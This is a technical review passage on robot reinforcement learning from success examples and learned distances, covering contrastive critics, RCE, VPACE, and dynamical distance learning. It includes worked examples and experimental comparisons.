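| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

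The last row is about a thousandfold improvement, but the humanoid still spends only 6% of its time at the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in the U-shaped maze, which is allowed because the objective depends only on where the robot ends up.

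Part of the reason is that depth changes what the critic represents. In a maze where the robot first has to move away from the goal, a 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind a wall, while a 64-layer critic gave scores that followed the route through the maze. VICE's classifier had the same fault as the 4-layer critic in the maze experiments of Li and colleagues.

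Better exploration also contributes. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by having one network collect data and training a deep and a shallow network only on that data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. A deep network therefore learns more from good data, but it can't make up for data that was never collected.

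On fixed datasets, however, extra depth brought little or no benefit, and in two of three mazes it made performance drastically worse. SAC learned faster at first in both humanoid mazes, and the deep networks caught up but did not surpass it. At 1,024 layers, the policy's training became unstable, so the researchers kept the policy at 512 layers and deepened only the critic. Training that version took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers. Each run used at least 100 million simulated steps, which would take nearly three years at the pace of the mug experiment.

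### Predicting when the robot arrives

*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) extends the contrastive approach by training the critic on short sequences of actions. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also extends it, keeping the same future-state distribution as its target. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue that the contrastive loss itself limits long-range planning. InfoNCE pushes the representations of different states apart even when the states are similar, and this can destroy information about which places are close together.

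Their critic instead predicts when the robot will reach the goal. For each future step, it estimates the probability that the robot arrives then, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. Unsuccessful attempts are still informative because they show that reaching the goal takes longer than the attempt lasted. With 32 layers, this method beat 64-layer contrastive networks in 7 of 12 simulated environments. When the researchers made a maze four times larger, contrastive learning succeeded in less than 30% of attempts and the new method in more than 80%.

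Predicting only the first arrival ignores how long the agent stays at the goal, which the future-state distribution takes into account. The humanoid reached its goal in 100% of attempts but lunged at it and fell, so it spent almost no time there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues fixed this by counting an arrival only if the humanoid stays for 32 consecutive steps. It then spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal, close to the 649 steps achieved by the 64-layer contrastive network.

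Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, train the distance between two representations to match the number of steps between them, but warn against using that distance alone to choose actions. Suppose one push always brings the mug to the coaster in 20 steps, while a harder push succeeds, also in 20 steps, only one time in ten and otherwise knocks the mug off the table. Both pushes get the same distance because it reflects only the successful attempts, but the future-state density is ten times lower for the harder push. Bohlinger and Peters therefore use separate predictions of when the robot will arrive and how long it will stay to choose actions. On seven simulated tasks, their method typically matched the best competitor's final performance with less than a third of the training.

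Both arrival-time methods count the robot as having arrived when it is within a fixed radius of the goal. That works for positions in a maze, but it brings back the hand-chosen distance that C-learning was designed to avoid.

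## Learning from a set of success examples, and what must be assumed about them

C-learning works towards a single goal state. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach and colleagues extended the approach to a set of success examples. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), uses these examples and recorded transitions (single steps) to train a classifier to predict, from a state and an action, whether the task will be done later. This classifier serves as the Q-function.

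The researchers first tried adapting C-learning to success examples. On a simulated pushing task, this version reached an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE.

### Predicting success from single steps

As in VICE, e = 1 means that the task is done at the current step, and p(e = 1 | s) is the probability that state s counts as done. RCE estimates

P(s, a) = (1 − γ)(p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …),

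where pₖ is the probability that the task is done k steps from now. At γ = 0.99, a mug that reaches the coaster after ten steps and stays there gives P = 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. A mug that slides across and is on the coaster for only one step gives 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. Maximising P therefore means finishing soon and keeping the task done.

An ordinary classifier for P would need a collection of states and actions that later led to success, which the user doesn't have. RCE uses bootstrapping instead. For each update, the program takes a success example s\* and draws an action a\* for it from the current policy. It also takes a recorded transition from (s, a) to s′ and draws the next action a′ from the policy. Training maximises the average of

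(1 − γ) log C(s\*, a\*) + γw log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)),

where w is again the classifier's odds at the next step.

The success example has the label 1. The recorded state counts as a success with weight γw and as a failure with weight 1, which is equivalent to giving it the single label γw/(1 + γw) with weight 1 + γw. If γ = 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.400 at the next step, then w = 0.667 and the label is 0.66/1.66 = 0.398, slightly below the next step's output.

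Let p\*(s) be the share of state s among the examples and p(s) its share in the recordings. Adding up the weights, as for C-learning, gives the ideal odds:

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) p\*(s)/p(s) + γE[w].

If p\*(s)/p(s) is proportional to p(e = 1 | s), this becomes, up to a constant factor, the Bellman equation that Eysenbach and colleagues derive:

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γE[w].

RCE is therefore equivalent to Q-learning with a reward of (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s), although the program never computes this reward. Its updates, like those of C-learning, provably converge if the values are stored in a table.

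The constant factor is the overall success rate, which appears in the derivation but not in the published loss. With an overall rate of 0.4, the published loss makes all the odds 2.5 times too large. This doesn't change which action scores highest, but it means the odds are only proportional to P.

### How often the user visited each state

The step from p\*(s)/p(s) to p(e = 1 | s) needs an assumption. By Bayes' rule,

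p(e = 1 | s) = pU(s | e = 1) pU(e = 1) / pU(s).

The first term, pU(s | e = 1), is the state's share of the success examples, written p\*(s) above. The second, pU(e = 1), is the user's overall success rate. The denominator, pU(s), is how often the user visits the state, whether or not the task is done there. The examples provide only the first term. The overall success rate scales all states equally, but the visit frequency can change how they rank.

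Suppose the task is to put things away on shelves. In the examples, 80% of the objects are on a high shelf and 20% on a low one, and the overall success rate is 0.4. Two different users could have supplied these examples:

| | High shelf | Low shelf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the examples | 80% | 20% |
| First user's visits | 40% | 10% |
| Resulting success rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second user's visits | 32% | 40% |
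| Resulting success rate | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The top-left success rate is 0.8 × 0.4/0.40, and the others are calculated the same way. The two shelves are equally good for the first user, but the low shelf usually fails for the second, perhaps because objects fall off it. More examples would not help tell the two users apart, because both would keep producing the same 80:20 split.

The usual solution is to assume that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's recordings, so that pU(s) = p(s). Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this to mean that the user has the same capabilities as the robot, and point out that earlier methods implicitly depend on the same assumption. For instance, VICE's ideal odds are proportional to p(e = 1 | s) only if its negatives have the same distribution as the user's visits. Another earlier method uses the density of the success examples as the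 reward. For the first user, that density is four times higher on the high shelf, although the two shelves are equally good.

The assumption fails when the user and the robot have different bodies or skills. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who puts things away at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose the first user supplies the examples, and the robot's recordings show the high shelf 10% of the time and the low shelf 40%. The formula then gives success rates of 0.32/0.10 = 3.2 and 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. A success rate can't exceed 1, but the loss doesn't enforce this limit. The hidden reward is 16 times higher for the high shelf, so at γ = 0.99 the best policy would take up to 275 extra steps to reach it rather than use the equally good low shelf.

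Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption in *Contrastive Example-Based Control* and point out that a user who assembles examples arbitrarily is implicitly defining a reward. If the robot's recordings show two endings equally often, and the user supplies ten photographs of one and one of the other, the first ending gets ten times the reward, even if the user meant only that both are acceptable. This issue is separate from the question of which details in the photographs matter.

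### Preparing for the worst case

Eysenbach and colleagues also consider the case where nothing is known about how often the user visited each state. In robust example-based control, the policy maximises its success rate under the pU(s) that makes that rate lowest.

Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let ρ be the overall success rate. The worst pU(s) is proportional to √(d(s)p\*(s)), and the success rate under it is

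ρ (Σ √(d(s)p\*(s)))².

The sum inside the brackets measures how much the policy's states overlap with the examples. It equals 1 − H²/2, where H² = Σ (√d(s) − √p\*(s))² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. Preparing for the worst case therefore means minimising this distance. For the shelves:

| Policy's time at the high and low shelf | Overlap | Worst-case success rate |
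| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The best policy divides its time between the shelves in the same proportions as the examples, even if one shelf is much easier to reach. The derivation allows success rates above 1. Excluding them would raise the values in the first and last rows to about 0.35 and 0.12 without changing the order.

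Eysenbach and colleagues argue that such a policy still succeeds if some of the examples later turn out to be mislabelled. But the policy also spends time in the mislabelled states. Of the two mug-placing policies compared under VICE, the one that never fails has an overlap of 0.31 with the examples, and the one that fails a fifth of the time has an overlap of 0.93. The Hellinger distance therefore also favours the worse policy.

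RCE can approach this behaviour without a change to its loss. In a two-dimensional navigation test with two groups of success states, RCE trained on a fixed, evenly spread set of transitions went straight to the nearer group. When it kept collecting data with the current policy, the final policy visited both groups. This is probably because p(s) rises wherever the policy goes most often, which also causes VICE's penalty on frequent successes.

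Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting theory is weak. They show that a policy whose states match the examples exactly is a fixed point of this process, meaning that further rounds need not change it. But a robot that starts away from the goal can't match the examples exactly, and they don't prove that training would lead to such a policy.

*f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and Durugkar, 2023) directly minimises a divergence of this general kind between the distribution of states the policy visits and a distribution over goals. The method did better than standard policy-gradient methods on a difficult grid, a maze and a simulated reaching task.

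### How RCE performed

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. A Sawyer arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, put the lid on a box and move an object to another bin. A robot hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. They made the arm's examples by placing the object and gripper directly in a finished position, so there was no user whose visits could match the robot's. But each task had essentially one kind of success, so errors in ranking different successes probably did little harm.

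RCE achieved higher returns than every competing method on all seven tasks. The competitors included VICE, its off-policy relative DAC, and two methods with a positive-unlabelled loss. None of them made any progress on bin picking or hammering. The closest competitor was SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), which gives a reward of 1 to example states and 0 to all others and then runs ordinary Q-learning. SQIL made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

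However, the comparison with SQIL was uneven. RCE took half of each training label from its prediction ten steps later, which substantially improved its results on pushing and drawer opening, while the SQIL baseline used only one-step predictions. *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used the original RCE code to give SQIL the same ten-step predictions and a similar classification loss. The two methods then performed almost identically, and SQIL with its usual squared-error loss did better than both on average. Most of RCE's reported advantage over SQIL therefore seems to come from the ten-step predictions rather than from recursive classification.

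Three other tasks used camera images. In one, the arm had to reach a red puck whose position varied. In another, the size of the red object changed between attempts, so the arm could never reproduce any of the example images exactly. RCE learned both tasks faster than the other methods. The third task was to clear an object off the table, and only RCE made progress on it. But every method, including RCE, failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks. The network that processed the images kept its random starting weights throughout, because training it often made the results worse.

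RCE sometimes needed far fewer than 200 success examples. About 100 were enough for a reaching task, 20 for pushing and one for opening the drawer. Labelling the starting states as failures didn't help. Performance stayed about the same on the hammering task and got worse on the door task.

RCE failed when its success examples came from full expert demonstrations instead of only finished states. The loss then also gave the label 1 to states on the way to the goal, so pushing the mug halfway and stopping there would earn reward. SQIL also did worse with these examples, although it was designed for full demonstrations.

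The classifier's outputs are poorly calibrated, so they aren't reliable estimates of the probability of success. On bin picking, they were generally too low, and the researchers had to use the higher of two classifiers' outputs, although the usual practice is to use the lower one to guard against overestimation. A policy can still choose good actions if the classifier ranks them correctly, but an operator couldn't use the classifier's output to decide whether an attempt is safe to start.

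### Using a fixed set of recordings

RCE normally keeps collecting data while it learns. Hatch and colleagues developed a method for existing recordings, called LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline), which uses the contrastive critic described in the previous section. For an ideal critic f, the exponential of f(s, a, s\*) is p₊(s\* | s, a)/p(s\*) . Averaging this over the success examples gives

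Σ p\*(s′) p₊(s′ | s, a)/p(s′),

where s′ now stands for any future state. This is the average of p\*/p over the robot's future, and so the same quantity that RCE estimates, apart from constants. The critic learns only from the recordings, so the program needs the examples only to compute the average.

As a result, LAEO needs few examples. On a simulated pushing task with camera images, it did as well with one success example as with 200, while a competing method that learns a reward classifier got worse with fewer examples. LAEO matched or beat the competing methods on all six tasks in the main comparison. In another test, where the gripper hid the block from the camera whenever it reached down to push, LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and the reward-classifier method in 33.9%.

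In all of these experiments except one with drawers in different positions, Hatch and colleagues had LAEO average f itself instead of its exponential, which changes what counts as a good action. Suppose one action makes half of the examples 10 times likelier than at a random moment and the other half 100 times less likely, while a second action leaves all of them as likely as at a random moment. The first action scores higher when the exponentials are averaged, by 5.0 to 1, but the second scores higher when f is averaged, by 0 to −1.15. The simplified objective therefore ranks a compromise between all the examples above reliably reaching some of them.

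Like other contrastive critics trained without bootstrapping, LAEO's critic evaluates the policies that collected the data, so the method can take only one step of policy improvement over them.

*Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) presents SMODICE, another method for fixed recordings. Its derivation starts from RCE's objective and finds a lower bound that is easier to maximise:

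−KL(d, p\*) + KL(d, pU) + a constant.

Here KL(d, p\*) is the KL divergence of the policy's states from the examples, and KL(d, pU) is their divergence from the user's visits. The second divergence is never negative, so leaving it out still gives a valid lower bound. SMODICE leaves it out, and because no other term involves the user's visits, it needs no assumption about them. But it again trains the policy to match the spread of the examples. The paper compares this to imitating an expert who can teleport to any success state in one step.

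SMODICE did best on all four of its example-based tasks and was the only method that learned to operate a simulated microwave. RCE, combined with an algorithm for fixed data, solved the other three tasks, but its performance fluctuated substantially during training.

### Values higher than success itself

SQIL and similar methods can fail even when their rewards are correct. Ablett and colleagues traced the problem to the Q-function, which may assign a higher value to an ordinary state than to the success examples.

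In their version of SQIL, example states have a reward of 0.1 and all other states −0.1. The program treats a success state as leading back to itself, so at γ = 0.99 its correct value is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and no state should have a higher value. Suppose that, partway through training, the network gives the success examples an average value of 8 and wrongly gives some other state a value of 9. The new training target for a success example is 0.1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.02. For a state that leads to the overvalued one, it is −0.1 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.81. Bootstrapping has spread the error, and the policy will steer the robot toward the overvalued state instead of the goal. Further training may correct the values, but the robot wastes practice in the meantime.

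Ablett and colleagues add a penalty to the Q-function's loss:

λ E[max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)²].

Q_max is the current average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible value, here −10. In the example, the overvalued state exceeds Q_max by 1, so with λ = 10 it adds a penalty of 10. States with values between the two limits add no penalty. Ablett and colleagues prove that training with the penalty can still find the best policy if the network can represent the correct Q-function for every policy.

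A single average for all the examples could cause trouble when there are several kinds of success. If the network assigns a value of 9 to the high shelf and 5 to the low shelf, and the two are equally common in the examples, the limit is 7. The penalty would then push down values above 7, even when they are correct because the state leads to the high shelf. Ablett and colleagues acknowledge that each of their tasks had roughly one kind of success and that they did not test the method on tasks with several.

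### Practising simpler tasks along the way

The full method, value-penalised auxiliary control from examples (VPACE), combines the penalty with auxiliary tasks that help the robot explore. For each main task, the user also supplies success examples for simpler auxiliary tasks, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing an object. Each task has its own policy and Q-function.

A scheduler switches between these policies during an attempt. One of its hand-written sequences is to reach, lift, do the main task, release, and repeat. The main task's Q-function learns from all the resulting data, so it trains on examples of lifting long before the main task's own policy can lift the object.

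This variety also makes overestimation worse. Ablett and colleagues tested this on a task where a simulated arm had to unstack and restack two blocks, comparing the Q-values along an attempt with the average value of the success examples. With auxiliary tasks but no penalty, the Q-values were on average above that value throughout the attempt, while adding the penalty kept them below it. Without the penalty, adding auxiliary tasks could produce worse policies than training on the main task alone.

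On 19 simulated tasks, VPACE generally learned faster and more steadily than the other methods and solved all but one, in which a robot hand had to move an object to a new place. The penalty did not reduce performance on any task. Variations on the restacking task show what mattered:

| Change to VPACE | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| λ of 1 or 100 instead of 10 | Negligible |
| 100 examples per task instead of 200 | Negligible |
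| 10 examples per task | Slower learning and a worse final policy |
| Full expert runs added to the examples | Lower peak performance |
| True success signal instead of examples | No progress on the main task in 500,000 steps |

The true success signal is a sparse reward, so it gives no guidance before the first success. Success examples are part of every training batch from the start, so the Q-function can learn early that finished states are valuable, and this value can spread to similar states the robot has already reached.

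On a real Franka arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer consistently in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL by itself never solved either task. At the reported pace, these times correspond to roughly 25,000 and 50,000 steps, compared with 6,200 for the mug. A printed marker made the tasks easier by giving the position of the drawer or door, so the policy did not have to learn from images. The gripper's motion was also restricted to a line for the drawer and a plane for the door.

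The user has to provide the extra examples and write the sequences by hand, which requires knowing which simpler skills the task involves. This is still easier than writing a shaped reward, because the user doesn't have to decide how many points a grasp is worth compared with a lift.

### Learning from labelled attempts

Two papers use the results of the robot's own attempts instead of a separate set of success examples. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) keeps a sparse reward for finishing the task and adds a reward for staying close to states from past successes and away from states from past failures. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to predict an attempt's probability of success from what has happened so far. Like RCE, it uses bootstrapping, but it learns from attempts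 labelled as successes or failures. The model continues to learn from new attempts as the policy changes.

Labelled failures remove the ambiguity about the user's visits. If the robot reached the low shelf in 50 attempts and 40 of them succeeded, its success rate from there is 0.8, however often a person would have used that shelf. But someone or something has to judge every attempt, and the model has no successes to learn from until the robot sometimes succeeds.

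## Dynamical distances: steps to the goal as a reward

A recording of a robot at work shows how many steps lie between any two states it passed through, even if the attempt failed. Kaelbling's 1993 algorithm learned step counts, but it stored them in a table, which could not cover camera images. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) train a neural network on such counts and use its output as the reward. Their method, dynamical distance learning (DDL), needs no success examples or labelled failures. The user only has to pick a goal from the states the robot has already reached, and in one version the program picks the goal instead.

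### Fitting the distance

The dynamical distance d(s, s′) is the average number of steps that the policy takes from s to s′, counting only attempts that visit s and later s′. Despite its name, it need not obey the triangle inequality. To estimate it, the program picks two time steps i and j from the same attempt, with i no later than j. The network receives the states sᵢ and sⱼ and learns to predict the gap between them by minimising the average of

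½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².

If the mug was at the edge of the table at step 30 and beside the coaster at step 75, the label for that pair is 45. An attempt of 200 steps contains about 20,000 pairs, so even a failed attempt provides plenty of labels.

DDL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one attempt and store the recording.
2. Train the distance network on recent recordings.
3. Choose a goal g from the states in those recordings.
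4. Train the policy with −d(s, g) as the reward for being in state s.

The reward rises gradually on the way to the goal, and it can do so even when the route includes a detour. In an S-shaped maze, the learned distances reflected the route around the walls, although the attempts started at random points, so the recordings covered the whole maze.

The label at step i of a T-step attempt can be at most T − i, the number of steps left. Suppose a robot hand, starting from some position, turns a valve to its target in 20 steps half of the time and in 150 steps the other half. If the hand comes to that position at step 100 of 200, only the fast runs reach the target in time, and the average label is 20 instead of 85. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the estimates towards zero, but they did not find it a major limitation in practice, since the bias is smaller for short distances.

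Waiting at the goal has the opposite effect, because the loss uses every later visit to a state, not just the first. If the hand reaches the target in 10 steps and then holds the valve still until step 200, the labels for the starting image paired with the goal image range from 10 to 200 and average 105. The goal image paired with itself gets an average label of about 48 instead of 0. The goal still scores better than the start, but the average labels are no longer travel times. The theory behind DDL avoids this by assuming that an attempt ends at the goal.

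Old recordings also cause errors, because the distance depends on the policy. If an early policy took 150 steps to wander to a position that the current one reaches in 30, an equal mixture of the two gives a distance of 90, which is wrong for both. DDL therefore trains the distance network on a pool of recent steps, 10,000 for a simulated four-legged robot and 100,000 for a real robot hand. On the real hand, that was about half of the training run, so the steps did not have to be very recent. The policy can still learn off-policy from older steps.

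### The risky route

A distance learned only from runs that reach the goal does not reflect the risk of failure. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to a goal. The risky route takes two steps, but the second step succeeds only with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The safe route takes three steps and always succeeds. Runs that end in the dead end never reach the goal, so they provide no label for the distance to it. The learned distance is therefore 2 by the risky route, whatever the value of p, and 3 by the safe route.

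A greedy policy always picks the action with the shortest distance, so it takes the risky route and, at p = 0.1, fails nine times out of ten.

Kaelbling's bootstrapped distance does not have this flaw. The dead end leads back to itself, so each update sets its estimate, D, to 1 plus its own previous value, and D keeps growing. The risky route's estimate is 2 + 0.9D, which is higher than the safe route's once D exceeds 1.1. Regression on recorded gaps has fixed labels but lacks this information. Hartikainen and colleagues draw both states from one recording because, with images or other continuous states, a policy almost never reaches a state chosen in advance, and the program could not count how often it misses.

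The problem also appears in experiments. Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, points out that step-count methods assume the goal is always eventually reached. Without that assumption, the expected number of steps can be infinite. In simulated robot tasks, Akella used regressed distances directly as the Q-function, and the resulting policies failed at almost all of the tasks. A critic that estimated the probability of reaching the goal at each future step solved every task with a good success rate. Bohlinger and Peters also report that a policy following their learned distance alone did not learn at all. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related bias in hindsight relabelling. When the world is partly random, training on goals that the robot happened to reach under-represents the unlucky outcomes.

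### Does adding up the distances help?

DDL does not choose actions greedily. Its policy minimises the discounted sum of the distances over the whole attempt,

d(s₀, g) + γd(s₁, g) + γ²d(s₂, g) + …

Hartikainen and colleagues argue that this makes a risky action unattractive if it later leaves the agent far from the goal. In their example, whether it does depends on the distance from the dead end to the goal, and the regression has no data for that distance. The table gives the summed cost after the starting state for p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, assuming the agent never leaves the dead end.

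| Distance assigned to the dead end | Risky route | Safe route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | 1.87 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 442 | 2.96 |

The safe route earns more total reward once the dead end has a distance above about 0.02, because the agent receives that distance as a penalty at every later step. A network will often output a larger distance for an unfamiliar state, but this is extrapolation, and the output could be too small if the dead end looks like the goal, as when a mug has fallen to the floor just beside the table. If the attempt ends at the dead end, these later penalties disappear. A reward that is negative at every step can then favour early failure, since a robot that falls over at once receives fewer penalties.

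An appendix to the paper sets out to show that summing favours safe actions. It charges 1 for each step, but 0 at the goal and in the terminal state, and one version of it also assumes that every attempt visits the goal. The sum of the distances then becomes the average of

Σ γᵗ(t + 1)

over the steps before the end. The step at time t counts t + 1 times because it lengthens the remaining journey from its own state and from each of the t states before it. Long runs are therefore disproportionately expensive. With γ close to 1, a route that always takes 10 steps costs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. A route that takes 2 steps half of the time and 18 the other half costs (3 + 171)/2 = 87, although it also averages 10.

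This penalizes slow runs but not failed ones. In the original example, the same formula gives the risky route a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3 and the safe route 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for every value of p, because time in the dead end adds no penalty. Penalizing that time would reverse the order, but the distance in the formula would then include failed runs, which the regression leaves out.

For worlds without randomness, a second appendix proves that a policy trained to minimise the summed distances of the old policy never takes longer to reach the goal than the old one did, and that once the policy stops changing, it takes the shortest path. The proof works outwards from the goal. Every step before the goal adds at least 1 to the total, so a longer run can have a lower total only if, at some moment, it is closer to the goal than the old run was at that moment. But the proof has already shown that the new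 policy finishes from such a closer state at least as fast as the old one, so the run can't be longer.

The proof assumes exact distances and a policy trained to its optimum in every round, while the actual program alternates small updates of both. The proof also requires the old policy to reach the goal from every relevant state, since d is undefined elsewhere. Early in training, the policy reaches the goal from few states. If the mug has reached the coaster along only one path, the network has no labels for the distance to the coaster from the rest of the table. Even a deterministic environment can have dead ends, such as when a mug is pushed off the table and stays on the floor.

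Later work shows how such extrapolation can fail. Bohlinger and Peters add a penalty that keeps a state and a goal far apart when no recording connects them. When they removed it, the learned distances in a maze followed the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the agent's travel time. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) labels pairs of states from different attempts with the largest possible distance. Without these pairs, the robot learned more slowly. The label is sometimes wrong, because states from different attempts may be only a few steps apart, but it does place a dead end far from a goal that only other attempts reached.

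Summing also worked better than greedy choice in DDL's simulated experiments, which were all deterministic. Hartikainen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that summing increases the relative difference between actions. When the goal is 50 steps away, stepping towards it rather than away from it changes the distance by 2 steps, or 4%, and the discounted sum by about 80, or 7% (at γ = 0.99). Errors of a few percent are therefore less likely to obscure which action is better.

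### Choosing the goal

DDL takes its goals from recent recordings because the distance network is reliable only for states like those in its training data. Sending the robot to a state it has already reached lets it explore from there, whereas random movements from the starting state rarely lead far. The policy first moves the robot toward the goal, and the program then replaces the policy with random actions for the last tenth of the attempt, which for the valve is the last 20 of 200 steps. If the hand has turned the valve by 90 degrees by then, a random twist might bring it to 100, and that position can become the next goal.

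In the version called DDLfP ("from preferences"), a person chooses the goal. For the real hand, the operator sees the final images of the last ten attempts next to the current goal, and types the number of the image closest to the desired result. The operator doesn't need a photograph of the finished task, a state the robot may not reach for hours. The operator chooses once every 10,000 steps, so a wrong choice wastes about 50 attempts on the wrong goal, but the distance labels stay correct because they come from the recordings.

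Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, criticise this scheme for limiting exploration to the state the person picked. In their method, people compare two states and say which is closer to the goal. Between questions, a network trained on the answers keeps choosing states to explore from. In simulation, with a program answering instead of people, this took about 50% fewer labels than DDL's direct choice. Human answers are not part of the policy's training objective, so wrong answers slow exploration but do not change what counts as reaching a goal. On a real robot that had already learned from five demonstrations, picking and placing took about 130 labels and 20 hours of training.

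The unsupervised version, DDLUS, has no user and takes as its goal the recorded state with the greatest estimated distance from the starting state. It keeps that goal until the policy finds a shorter way there or random exploration reaches somewhere farther. Hartikainen and colleagues don't promise that the results will be useful. The rule favours states that take long to reach, and because it picks the maximum of a learned function, it also favours states whose distance the network overestimates. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) uses the distances to generate practice goals. It also replaces the regression with classification, dividing the possible distances into ranges and predicting the right one.

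### Turning a valve and learning to run

In the real-robot test, a hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as input. DDLfP learned the task in 8 hours with ten choices by the operator, all within the first 4 hours. The operator made one choice every 10,000 steps, so the whole run took about 200,000 steps, compared with 6,200 for pushing the mug.

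The result was comparable to training on a hand-designed shaped reward, and to VICE with 20 images of the turned valve. DDLfP therefore saved labour without improving the final behaviour. VICE needs somebody to put the valve in its final position and photograph it before training, while DDLfP needs somebody available during training who only presses a key and can do so remotely. The task also suits DDL because the hand can turn the valve back after a mistake, so the problem of the risky route hardly arises.

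A simulated version of the valve task compared the rewards themselves:

| Reward | From exact positions | From images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDL distance | Learned | Learned |
| Bootstrapped distance | Failed | Failed |
| −1 per step until the goal, with hindsight relabelling | Learned | Failed |

Bootstrapping would have kept the information about dead ends, but it did not produce usable distances in this comparison. Only the way the network learned the distance was changed, so the fixed labels seem to be why DDL's distances were usable. Hindsight relabelling had the same human-chosen goals as DDL but failed when learning from images, which suggests that a graded reward matters most when the network also has to learn to interpret camera input.

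*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) uses recorded gaps to set the scale of short distances and bootstrapped targets to learn long ones. In one task, 81% of the recorded steps reduced the learned distance to the goal. The failure in the valve test therefore shows that bootstrapped distances from images need more support than Hartikainen and colleagues gave them, not that they fail in general.

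For simulated walking and running, DDLfP used 100 choices, while an earlier preference method by Christiano and colleagues used 750. In both cases, a program that knew the true reward made the choices. For DDLfP it picked the best of five states, and for the earlier method it picked the better of two sequences. The 100 five-way choices can convey at most 232 bits of information, less than a third of the 750-bit maximum for the two-way choices. DDLfP learned faster and reached a higher final score on every task except Hopper, a one-legged robot.

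Part of the difference in speed is due to the earlier method's use of an on-policy algorithm. DDL also solves a narrower problem. A single goal state far down the track can specify running forward, but it can't specify running smoothly, which people can indicate by comparing two sequences.

The experiments without a user compared DDLUS with DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), which learns a set of behaviours that differ as much as possible. DDLUS moved the simulated robots farther from their starting points, in various directions. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that this measure suits a method that seeks distant states. DDLUS also learned to balance a double pendulum on a cart without any reward. In that task, an attempt ends when the pendulum falls, so a state can be many steps from the start only if the pendulum has stayed up for that long. Seeking distant states might not produce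 useful behaviour in a task where failures don't end the attempt.

### Steps compared with visual similarity

Li and colleagues compared MURAL with DDL on mazes and simulated robots, and MURAL learned more efficiently. Mendonca and colleagues tested DDL on a wider range of goal images. Their own method, LEXA, trains a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. The policy practises in runs predicted by this model, and the distance network learns from the same runs. The model can generate any amount of data from the current policy without moving the robot, so LEXA avoids DDL's need for recent recordings. A separate policy explores by seeking situations where the predictions of several networks differ.

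They also ran LEXA with a different reward, the similarity between the world model's representations of the current state and the goal. The table gives the percentage of goal images that each method reached.

| Task | DDL | LEXA, steps | LEXA, similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating objects in a kitchen | 0 | 37.5 | 6.0 |
| Moving blocks between bins | 35.4 | 69.4 | 45.8 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 22.5 | 31.4 | 56.1 |
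| Poses of a two-legged robot | 40.0 | 36.7 | 73.1 |

Mendonca and colleagues attribute DDL's weak results mainly to poor exploration, since it had no separate policy for exploring. In the kitchen, it may never have produced the recordings it needed to learn a useful distance.

Step counts worked better than similarity when the robot had to move objects, and worse when only its own pose mattered. An arm fills much of the image, so a reward based on similarity can rise a long way when the arm reaches the right position, even if the block hasn't moved. The arm's position adds little to a distance in steps because the robot can change it quickly, while moving the block takes much longer. A distance in steps weights each detail of a goal image by how long the policy needs to change it. This is often closer to what a user cares about than the number of matching pixels, but not always. If turning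 the mug's handle takes as many steps as pushing the mug onto the coaster, they get equal weight.

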